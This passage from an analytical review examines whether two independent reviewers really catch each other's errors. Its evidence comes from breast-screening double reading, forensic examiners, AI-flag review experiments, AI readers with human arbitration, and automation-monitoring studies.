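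Readers probably share a smaller part of their misses than of their false recalls. In Norway, both radiologists saw nothing in 735 of the women who later had an interval cancer. If 20 to 25% of these cancers were visible, both readers missed about 150 to 180 that they could have found. In another 697 cancers, one reader saw something and the other did not. By this rough estimate, when one reader misses a visible cancer, the other also misses it about a third of the time. A second reader is therefore more useful for catching missed cancers than for preventing false recalls. To prevent false recalls, the programme needs arbitration or further tests.

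### Why the influence looks smaller than in firearms work

In the Dutch firearms casework, reviewers disagreed about 70% less often in open review than in blind review. In English screening, seeing the first reader's decision made second readers only about 15% less likely to disagree with a recall. The influence would look even smaller across all mammograms, because most are so clearly normal that two readers would agree on them anyway.

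The English figure isn't typical of all screening. In the Dutch region, disputed cases made up 57% of recalls in blinded months and 29% in open months. Given the recall rates, that works out to about 19 disagreements per 1,000 women in blinded months and 8 in open months. Screening readers can evidently be influenced almost as much as firearms examiners.

The English effect may be weak partly because many second readers never used the first opinion. The records show whether the software displayed it, but not whether the second reader took notice. If noticing a colleague's recall removed 70% of disagreements, as in the firearms work, about one second reader in five taking notice would be enough to produce the English result. Readers in this programme must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they have little time to study a colleague's opinion. Some nominally blinded readers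 could also have looked up the first decision in the paper notes, though Cooper and colleagues think this was rare.

The second reader's seniority may have reduced the first reader's influence, whereas in the firearms laboratory the first examiner's higher status increased it. English second readers performed better than first readers whether or not they were blinded, which Cooper and colleagues take as a sign that senior staff more often read second. The Scottish results suggest that senior readers are less inclined to follow a junior colleague.

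Firearms examiners also have a wider range of answers than screening readers. An examiner can move one step along a scale towards a colleague's answer while conceding little. A screening reader mainly decides whether to recall the woman, so a small change of opinion often leaves that decision the same.

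## Experiments on machine scores and irrelevant background information

Blinded reviewers often see the same additional information alongside the images or prints they judge. For example, two face examiners may see the same ranking of candidates, or the same criminal record beside a photo. Like the bank's score of 91, this information can lead both to the same wrong answer, even if neither sees the other's decision.

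Suppose a reviewer who sees no score has a 10% chance of confirming each of the 1,000 wrong flags from the earlier example. The organisation then starts to display the score. For 100 of the wrong flags, the score is close to the maximum, and the chance of confirmation rises to 55%. For the other 900, it is barely above the threshold, and the chance falls to 5%. One reviewer still confirms 100 wrong flags, so the score would appear harmless in a test of individual accuracy. But two blinded reviewers now both confirm 32.5 wrong flags instead of 10. The numbers are the same as for the look-alikes, but here the organisation's own display made some flags harder than others. If only one of the two reviewers sees the score, both confirm 10, as they would if their errors were independent.

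*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasters who consult language models, gives two conditions for shared errors of this kind across many organisations. Different models must have similar biases, so that switching supplier doesn't help, and people must absorb those biases. Two reviewers of the same system's flags meet the first condition automatically, so whether they share its errors depends on how much of its bias they absorb.

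### What examiners know about the suspect

In the best-known experiment on contextual contamination, Itiel Dror and David Charlton (2006) gave six experienced fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that they had each judged years earlier in real cases. Each examiner received eight pairs, four they had judged to be matches and four they had excluded. For half the pairs, the instructions included a detail that contradicted the earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

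The examiners changed 4 of the 24 decisions that came with such a detail, or 17%. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites this figure, as do others. However, the examiners also changed 2 of the 24 decisions that came without any detail. If the six changes were spread at random across the 48 decisions, at least four would be among the suggestive cases a third of the time. One examiner made three of the six changes.

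The direction of the changes also makes the 17% figure less alarming. In all four cases where a hint may have swayed the examiner, the examiner abandoned an identification after a hint that the suspect was innocent. None of the 12 hints of guilt turned an exclusion into an identification. This is consistent with Langenburg's study, in which specialists became less willing to declare a match when they saw an earlier conclusion.

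A stronger suggestion had a larger effect. Dror and colleagues told five other examiners that they were looking at the pair of prints the FBI had wrongly matched in 2004. Each examiner was actually looking at a pair they had themselves called a match about five years before, and four of the five no longer called it a match.

Background information seems to matter most when the prints are unclear. In another of Dror's experiments, 27 students judged that 47% of ambiguous pairs matched when they had no background story, and 58% after they read about violent crimes and saw distressing photographs. The stories made no difference to clear pairs. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar patterns in experts' judgements of fingerprints, bite marks and polygraph charts. Shared background information therefore has the most influence on items that already mislead several people, where a second reviewer is least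 useful even without it.

### The top of the candidate list

The evidence is better on how the order of a database search's results affects examiners. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists of 15 candidate prints during their normal casework and varied the position of the matching print. According to Stewart and Kukucka's summary, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. They made false identifications at the top of the list even when the matching print was further down. The position of the matching print also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive.

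Spending more time on the top candidate usually makes sense, because the software lists the most similar prints first. It causes problems only when the software is wrong. A second examiner given the same list in the same order will also concentrate on the top and hurry through the bottom. If each examiner received the list in a different random order, they could be just as biased and still make their mistakes on different prints.

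In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Gibb and Riemen describe a police fingerprint service that is considering whether to shuffle the candidate list and hide the score. Its examiners already can't see the candidates' names. The service wants more research on how the change would affect results before making it.

### Scores and criminal records in a face search

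Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to act as facial examiners in two simulated searches. In each, participants compared a surveillance image of a robber with three candidates that face recognition software had supposedly returned. None of the candidates was the robber, so every identification was an error.

In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the face with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. But the scores did not affect whom participants accused. Of the 110 who picked a suspect, about a third chose each candidate.

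In the other search, the researchers randomly gave one candidate a record of similar crimes, another a prison stay at the time of the robbery, and the third a history of service in the Coast Guard. These details affected the ratings (3.53, 3.22 and 3.14, respectively) less than the scores had, but they did affect whom participants accused. Of the 84 participants who picked a suspect, 51.2% chose the man with the record, and 26.2% chose the man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison.

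Suppose two of these participants saw the same details but worked separately. Both would accuse the man with the record 8.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% if the accusations had been spread evenly. The chance that both accuse the same man, whoever he is, rises only from 10.6% to 12.1%. In this example, shared background information only slightly increases the number of shared errors, but many more of them fall on the man with the record.

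The experiment has serious limits. The participants had no training, and neither search included a true match, so the experiment can't show whether the scores would have helped people find one. All the men in the search with scores were White and all those in the other were Black, so race could explain why only the background details changed the accusations. Participants also did badly on an attention check. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on its six statements, but only 21 people would have remained, so they kept everyone. They argue that inattention usually weakens such effects, so the true ones are probably larger. That is plausible for the criminal record, but we can learn little from the scores' lack of effect on accusations, since some participants may hardly have noticed the numbers.

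A machine's decision may influence people about as much as another person's. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision about whether the faces belonged to the same person. The label shifted their ratings equally whether the researchers attributed it to a person or a computer. An office that hides the first reviewer's decision but displays the software's "match" may therefore still bias later reviewers.

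Telling reviewers to ignore the label doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from influencing them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm's wrong labels made people less accurate even though they had been told to ignore them. Skilled examiners may resist better, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* points out that neither that experiment nor Howard's measured how good the participants were at recognising faces.

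Hiding the output of a good machine also deprives reviewers of useful information. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed participants the real output of a system that was right about every pair in the test. Every participant would have done better by copying it. People who saw a similarity score were as accurate as those who saw only the system's yes or no, but the yes-or-no group leaned more towards "match" and was overconfident about difficult pairs.

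### When rejecting a flag takes more work

The review form can also bias all reviewers in the same direction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants could accept each figure or mark it as wrong, and a randomly chosen group also had to type in the correct value for each figure they marked as wrong.

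The people who had to type corrected fewer figures and accepted more of the wrong ones. They also made fewer needless corrections, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). An organisation may care much more about one of these errors than the other. If a bank's two reviewers can confirm a flag with one click but have to write a justification to reject it, both have the same reason to confirm a wrong flag and leave an honest customer's card blocked.

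A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people were already trying their best at a difficult task. The errors that people missed support the second explanation. Participants caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, and more effort doesn't help much if a reviewer doesn't know the rule. Two people who check separately would both miss about 3% of the wrong digits, or somewhat more if some are harder to spot than others, and at least 48% of the errors about rules.

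Participants' attitudes to AI affected their performance more than money did. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who liked AI. An organisation that recruits its reviewers from the people who asked for the AI system may therefore get two reviewers who are both inclined to trust it on the same flags.

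### Machine-written explanations

Many systems now attach a written reason to each flag. In theory, a bad reason could help a reviewer notice that the flag is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that were too hard for the participants to solve. Each person judged whether eight answers from a language model were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. The last column of this table is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

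| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 5, so people's judgements became slightly more accurate. With 25 people in each group, a difference of five or six points in the last column could easily be chance, and so could the apparent benefit of seeing arguments for and against. A much clearer result is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers no matter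 what they read.

In two other studies, explanations also made people rely more on wrong outputs. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. People also took longer to decide, and their decision times varied more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model provided clickable sources.

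*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that written explanations from a language model helped people correct many more of an AI's errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People corrected 27.5% of the errors when they saw only the AI's prediction and 47.5% when they also saw an explanation. With explanations, they also agreed with more of the AI's correct predictions. If two people worked separately, both would fail to correct at least 53% of the errors without explanations and at least 28% with them.

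The difference may come from whether people can check the explanation. An LSAT question includes the text its answer depends on, so a reader can check the explanation against it, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that their participants couldn't verify. By this reasoning, "the customer has never paid from this country before" is a useful reason to attach to a flag because a reviewer can look it up in the account history. "The payment resembles known fraud" is less useful because it could sway both reviewers in the same direction without giving them anything to check.

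Even a checkable reason can direct two reviewers to the same part of the file and away from the rest. Individual acceptance rates can't show this.

### Do people who see the same output make the same mistakes?

Most of these experiments measure reviewers one at a time. If a score makes each reviewer err more often, two reviewers will usually share more errors, but the correlation between their errors could rise or fall. Researchers have to compare reviewers' errors item by item to find out which.

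In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues had 336 medical trainees classify 30 lung scans as cancerous or benign. The AI classified 25 of them correctly. Trainees who saw its output while they worked were 75.5% accurate, and those who never saw it were 67.8% accurate. He and colleagues then simulated committees of three trainees who voted by majority, and compared their accuracy with what it would have been if the members' errors were independent. Unaided committees fell 5.1 percentage points short of that benchmark, and assisted ones fell 2.3 points short. By a rough calculation, seeing the same output reduced the correlation between trainees' errors from about 0.2 to a little under 0.1.

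The mechanism at the start of this section predicts the opposite. One reason for the difference is that the trainees often ignored the AI when it was wrong. They erred on 33% of the scans it got wrong and 23% of those it got right, a gap that adds only about 0.01 to the error correlation. The AI also probably helped with some scans that would otherwise have misled many trainees, which reduced shared difficulty. A shared score can therefore make reviewers more independent if the machine errs on different items than they do and they notice its mistakes.

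People don't always notice an AI's errors. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with help from simulated AI systems that favored certain races. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias without the AI but followed a severely biased one around 90% of the time. Two people who each follow it that often will both follow it at least about 80% of the time, even if they never meet. Reviewers can seldom prove a recommendation wrong from a résumé, whereas a trainee may see something on a scan that the AI misread.

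In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled the same quotes. They agreed unanimously more often when the interface had already filled in a language model's suggestions, and their majority decisions moved towards the model's. This shows that a shared suggestion can produce agreement between people. It doesn't show that they made more errors, because the task was subjective. Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can make the work look better than it is.

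Hiding the score may come too late if reviewers have already learned from the machine. Some of He and colleagues' trainees saw the AI's output only in a workshop before the test. They were more accurate than trainees who had never seen it (71.0%), but their committees fell 6.4 points short of what independent judgments would give, the largest gap of any group. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) cite their earlier experiment, in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after it stopped assisting them. In their new experiments, a warning about AI errors reduced this effect, but while the AI was assisting them, warned people still made more errors than people who worked without it.

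None of these experiments gave pairs of working professionals real flags with and without the score. Breast-screening trials in which AI gives one of the opinions come closer to that design. The participants in this section's experiments were mostly students, trainees or members of the public. Many of the tests also had about as many right answers as wrong ones, while most flags in a real queue may be wrong.

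The encouraging result from the lung scans is especially hard to apply to false positives. The AI helped those trainees because it was right about five scans in six. In a queue of flags, every false positive is already a machine error, so a low score can at best be a sign that the flag is weak. The closest equivalent is the five scans that the AI misread, where the average trainee still made the AI's mistake a third of the time. Five scans are too few to show how often two trainees would both make it on the same scan.

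## Trials in which AI gives one of the opinions

An AI system can also replace one of the two readers, with its opinion counting as much as a colleague's. The AI isn't given the other reader's decision, so it can't copy it, and having a second reader doesn't make it less thorough. It may also miss different cancers than people do. But people still check its opinion or settle its disagreements with the other reader, and they may trust it too much or too little.

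Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women, with 39 months of follow-up. Before arbitration, the AI and the first human reader together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had found. The first reader was one of those two, so the AI must have found all 231 of the cancers they missed. Part of the gain came from recalling more women, since the AI marked 6.5% of them for recall and the first reader 5.5%. Several of the researchers, including Kelly, work for Google.

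### Radiologists who check a first reading

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond when the first opinion comes from AI. Five radiologists and a commercial AI gave first readings of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed every woman's images with a first reader's marks on them, and their decision was final. The researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the reviewer was told which. All marks were plain boxes, so their style did not reveal the source. The reviewers made 1,760 decisions, counting each breast separately.

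| First reading by | Accuracy of the first reading | Decisions the reviewer changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 20% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 7% | 85.0% |

Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first because its readings were much less accurate than the radiologists'. The researchers had set its threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the average radiologist. At that setting, it flagged 28.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 15.5% for the radiologists. The reviewers then made up more than half of the difference in accuracy. When the analysis controlled for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one.

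Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists check a machine's work more closely than a colleague's. But the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Reviewers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those about small ones, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. A harmless lump that looked enough like a tumour to mislead the AI usually misled the reviewer too, so a person and a machine can also find the same cases difficult.

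Unlike in ordinary screening, more than a third of the women in the test had cancer, and the reviewers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Sossavi and colleagues calculate that at a normal cancer rate, the reviewers would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women after an AI reading and 168 after a human one. English centres recall about 40 of every 1,000.

### Telling the reviewer that the first reader was an AI

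Telling reviewers the source of a mark is a better test of their attitudes to AI, because it doesn't change the mark. According to the paper, reviewers corrected 13.6% of the first reader's errors when they did not know the source and 19.1% when they did.

The paper's description of these percentages can't be right. Its table of outcomes shows 446 wrong first readings, of which the reviewers corrected 213, or 48%. The published significance test fits 60 corrections in one group of 440 readings and 84 in another. About 440 AI readings had their source disclosed and about 440 had it hidden, each roughly a quarter of the 1,760 decisions. The percentages therefore probably give corrections as a share of all AI readings, including the correct ones. If both groups contained about the same number of errors, disclosure increased corrections by 40%, as the published percentages imply, but reviewers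 corrected a much larger share of the errors than either percentage suggests.

The table also conflicts with other figures in the paper. It shows that 74.7% of first readings were correct, but an even mix of the AI's and the radiologists' readings should give about 79%. The direction of the disclosure effect is therefore more reliable than its size. One author, Mickaël Tardy, works for Hera-MI, which sells the AI. The company would benefit from a finding that radiologists correct its product's mistakes, although the result for final accuracy was unfavourable to it.

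Reviewers also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked. All 13 marks came from the AI, which the reviewers knew in seven cases but not in the other six. Distrust of machines can't explain those six dismissals, so the marks themselves may have been the problem. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some tumours were subtle, some boxes fitted badly, and false alarms elsewhere in the images may have distracted the reviewers. Disclosing the source of the marks seems to have led to about 24 more corrections and only one more dismissed cancer.

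An AI label doesn't affect reviewers in every field. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), people reviewed short pieces of code labelled at random as the work of a junior or very senior programmer, with or without help from AI. The programmer's stated seniority biased their ratings, but disclosed AI use did not.

### Trials that hid the source

A reviewer may often change an AI's opinions because the reviewer distrusts the AI or because the AI is often wrong. Two trials in other kinds of imaging separated these explanations by not telling any reviewer whether an opinion came from the AI.

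In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, three senior radiologists checked initial diagnoses made from newborns' brain scans. They changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of those by junior radiologists. They could not tell which diagnoses were the AI's, so the difference must come from the diagnoses and the images that came with them. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 97.5% when the AI made the initial diagnosis and 97.9% when a junior radiologist did. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* had a similar result for heart scans. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's initial measurements and 27.2% of those by sonographers, the technicians who take the scans.

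Reviewers changed the AI's opinions less often than people's in both trials, but more often in the mammography study. How accurate the AI was compared with the human first readers probably explains much of this, so an organisation can't tell whether its reviewers trust a machine too much just by counting how often they overrule it.

In the trial with newborns, the senior radiologist's opinion also depended on the first reader in a way that hiding the source can't remove. The first reader, whether AI or human, chose which still images from the scan the radiologist saw. In an earlier test, the AI missed a case in which the damage was small and lay between the frames it had selected. A second reader who received only those frames would have missed it too.

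### How arbitration discarded the AI's extra cancers

An AI reader tends to disagree with the first reader more often than a second human does, which sends more cases to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined what arbitrators do with the AI's opinions. They used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres to compare double reading by the two original readers with a version that kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader with the Google system that Kelly and colleagues had tested.

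The study excluded 8.7% of the women because the AI couldn't process their images, and a few more because their records were incomplete. Among the remaining 45,602 women, 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated all recalls. The arbitrators saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening and the human readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes around the areas the AI flagged as suspicious, but not its scores.

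In this table, a woman counts as recalled before arbitration if either reader wanted to recall her. Next-round cancers are those the programme found at the following screening, three years later.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
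| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women not recalled | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

After arbitration, the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning the researchers could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in either sensitivity or the share of healthy women not recalled. The number of initial human readings would fall by 46%, even counting the two readings still needed for each woman the AI couldn't process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other.

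Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, 31 remained flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, so the difference fell from about 73 cancers to 10.

An AI can be independent of the first reader and still contribute little to the final decision if the arbitrators make the same mistakes as the first reader. Suppose the AI flags 40 tumours that the first reader missed, and all 40 go to arbitration. If the arbitrators, who have similar training, also see nothing suspicious in 30 of them, the programme recalls only 10 of the women. Without arbitration, either reader could trigger a recall. With it, a person must confirm the AI's finding, so the AI's flags are most likely to be overruled when it detects something people don't see.

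### Whether the arbitrators were right to overrule the AI

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it within 39 months. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 recalls of healthy women. Accepting all 2,400 recalls would have raised the recall rate in the AI arm from 3.9% to about 9%, and only one in 26 of the extra women recalled would have had cancer, compared with one in five of the women the arbitrators did recall.

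Even some of the 93 correct recalls were right by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them. Examining the wrong place might not have found the cancer. The AI had marked only the right place in another 24 cases, and in the rest it had also marked a wrong place or missed a second cancer. The figures before arbitration therefore overstate how well the AI detected cancer. It flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers, but marked the right place in only 16%.

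The arbitrators often had information the AI lacked. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. In about two-thirds of those cases, the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision. A suspicious area is less worrying if it looked the same three years earlier.

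Not all the dismissals were reasonable, however. The programme had found 13 of the 93 cancers at the original screening, so people had been able to see that something was wrong. In the 24 cases where the AI had marked only the cancer, the arbitrators were looking at the right place and still rejected the flag.

The arbitrators may also have required stronger evidence to accept a flag from the AI than one from a colleague. They kept about a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers flagged in the AI arm and about two-fifths of those flagged in the human arm. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI's extra cancers were probably harder for people to see. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

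A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD provides better evidence of a double standard. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist. Such a large gap would be unlikely if the panel deciding on recalls had applied the same standard to both. The panel seems to have recalled women with weak signs of cancer when a lone radiologist flagged them, but only women with strong signs when the AI did. The averages don't prove this, since the AI's flags might have included more obvious cancers, but two radiologists seldom both miss an obvious cancer.

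### Reviewing what only the AI flagged

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, which used AI in live screening of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland. The software withheld its results until the readers had finished ordinary double reading and arbitration, then released the cases that it would have recalled but the readers had not. Two or three senior readers reviewed these 1,345 cases and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by about 10%.

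Four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration before the AI's flag reopened the cases. In each case, one of the two original readers had presumably wanted to recall the woman, and the arbitrator had decided against it.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar procedure used in Germany with different software. The AI's flags were discussed at a consensus meeting along with those of the two human readers, who had not seen the AI's results while reading. The German figures here are the results with AI added minus those of double reading.

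| | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Flagged only by the AI | 1,345 | 861 |
| Recalled after review | 55 (4.1%) | 149 (17.3%) |
| Cancers found | 11 | 10 |
| Share of these recalls that were correct | 20% | 6.7% |

The German panel recalled four times as large a share of the women flagged only by the AI as the Scottish reviewers did, but found only slightly more cancers per flag (1.2% compared with 0.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). This suggests the Scottish reviewers missed few additional cancers by being strict. However, the two programmes used different software, and one AI's flags may have been more useful than the other's.

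The Scottish reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases. They recalled seven women in these cases, three of whom had cancer. They rejected flags mostly because comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change, which accounted for more than half of the rejections, and most of the others because the marked area looked harmless.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were right, because the study has no follow-up for interval cancers. In the London study, 93 of the 2,400 AI recalls that arbitrators overruled, or 3.9%, involved women with cancer. If the same share applied in Scotland, about 50 of the women whose flags were dismissed would be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The AI would have marked the wrong place in some of these women, and some of the cancers would not have been detectable yet. Even so, the reviewers could have dismissed more correct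 flags than the 11 they acted on.

de Vries and colleagues also simulated dropping the second human reader whenever the first reader and the AI both saw nothing suspicious. At one setting of the AI, this would have cut human readings by 37% without missing any of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. For those women, the second human reader added nothing that showed up during the study. But a simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that often no second person would look. Several of the researchers worked for the companies behind the AI, though the companies had no access to the workspace where the study team did its analysis.

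The studies differ on how much the cancers found by AI matter. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly, while the 13 cancers the AI missed included four of an aggressive type. Kelly and colleagues classed 93% of the 231 extra cancers in their study as high-risk. The two teams used different software and definitions, so a programme can't assume either result will apply to its own system.

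### Trusting the AI's silence but not its flags

Readers can also trust AI too much. In *Automation bias in action*, ten British screening readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If two readers made their errors independently, they would both miss 8% of these cancers without the AI and 37% with it. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's errors, so the overall harm in ordinary screening would be much smaller.

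This result is compatible with the dismissals in London and Scotland. Readers can examine a box on an image and reject it, and they get plenty of practice at this because most boxes in screening are false alarms. An image without a box gives them nothing to check. The same radiologist could therefore dismiss a correct flag on one image and overlook a tumour on another because the software had not marked it.

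For a programme that already has two human readers, overlooking a tumour that the AI did not flag is a more serious problem than dismissing a correct flag. When the London arbitrators dismissed the AI's correct flags, they mostly gave up a possible improvement, and the AI arm still found about as many cancers as the human arm. But a reader who relies on the AI when it flags nothing can miss a cancer that they would have found without it. Hiding the AI's output until the reader has decided, as in Scotland, prevents this but does not stop people from dismissing correct flags later.

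Showing radiologists the AI's output does not necessarily make screening worse. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's mammograms, and also showed them its findings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with this system and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, among nearly 106,000 women. The difference, roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, could be due to chance. If the radiologists missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, its help with other cancers seems to have made up for those misses.

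## Experiments on teams that monitor automated systems

A second person who watches a machine could make the first one either more or less careful. But estimates of what a second breast-screening reader adds usually assume that the first reader would be just as careful alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, cites a 1989 study of social loafing by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as they did alone. The presence of others can also improve performance. In a 1920 experiment by the psychologist Floyd Allport, 93% of participants thought of more word associations in company than alone.

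### Two-person crews in a flight simulator

Skitka's group had students use a simplified flight simulator. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid announced these events and indicated what to press. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so a student who checked them could catch the aid's errors.

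The first experiment tested whether the aid made people less watchful. Eighty students each handled 100 events. Half of the students had the aid, which failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. (Elsewhere the report puts accuracy on these events with the aid at 65%, which would mean 2.1 missed events.) The aid still helped overall, raising correct responses from 84 to 89 out of 100. Students who felt more strongly that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of omission (r = 0.44) and of commission (r = 0.66). They may have loafed because they treated the machine as a partner, but they answered the questions about responsibility afterwards and may have been explaining errors they had noticed.

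In the second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in two-person crews, all with the aid. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and worked on multiplication problems. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not.

On average, crews and individuals missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Skitka found no significant difference between crews and individuals on either measure. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), describes the two as equally likely to make these errors.

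That wording is a little too strong. If crew members had missed events independently, the overall average of 1.85 missed events would have reflected about 2.6 for individuals and 1.1 for crews. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected that gap, but it could easily have failed to detect a gap of half an event, so a second person may have helped slightly.

The results also don't show why crews did so poorly. Both people may have watched less, the co-pilot may have been too busy multiplying, or the co-pilot may have noticed a problem and failed to convince the pilot.

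Training about automation bias reduced only one kind of error, following wrong directives. Students who received it followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every directive did not reliably reduce this number (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid failed to announce them. A wrong directive gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses an event, as when software marks nothing on a mammogram.

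### Counting cross-checks in a simulated chemical plant

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured effort directly by counting how often people checked the automation. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that reported on reaction chambers. A report might read "temperature high" and list the system's planned response. To verify a report, a participant had to click on two readings, and only opening both counted as a full cross-check.

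Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same 144 reports, and learned that only the pair's joint performance would count. Partners could not copy each other because a partition separated them, the researchers told them not to talk, and neither could see what the other had checked. The last row of this table is calculated from the first.

| | Reports fully checked | Reports left unchecked |
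|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 31.7 |
| One person with a partner | 84.6 | 59.4 |
| Both partners combined | 125.0 | 19.0 |
| Two people, independent, each as diligent as one alone | 137.0 | 7.0 |

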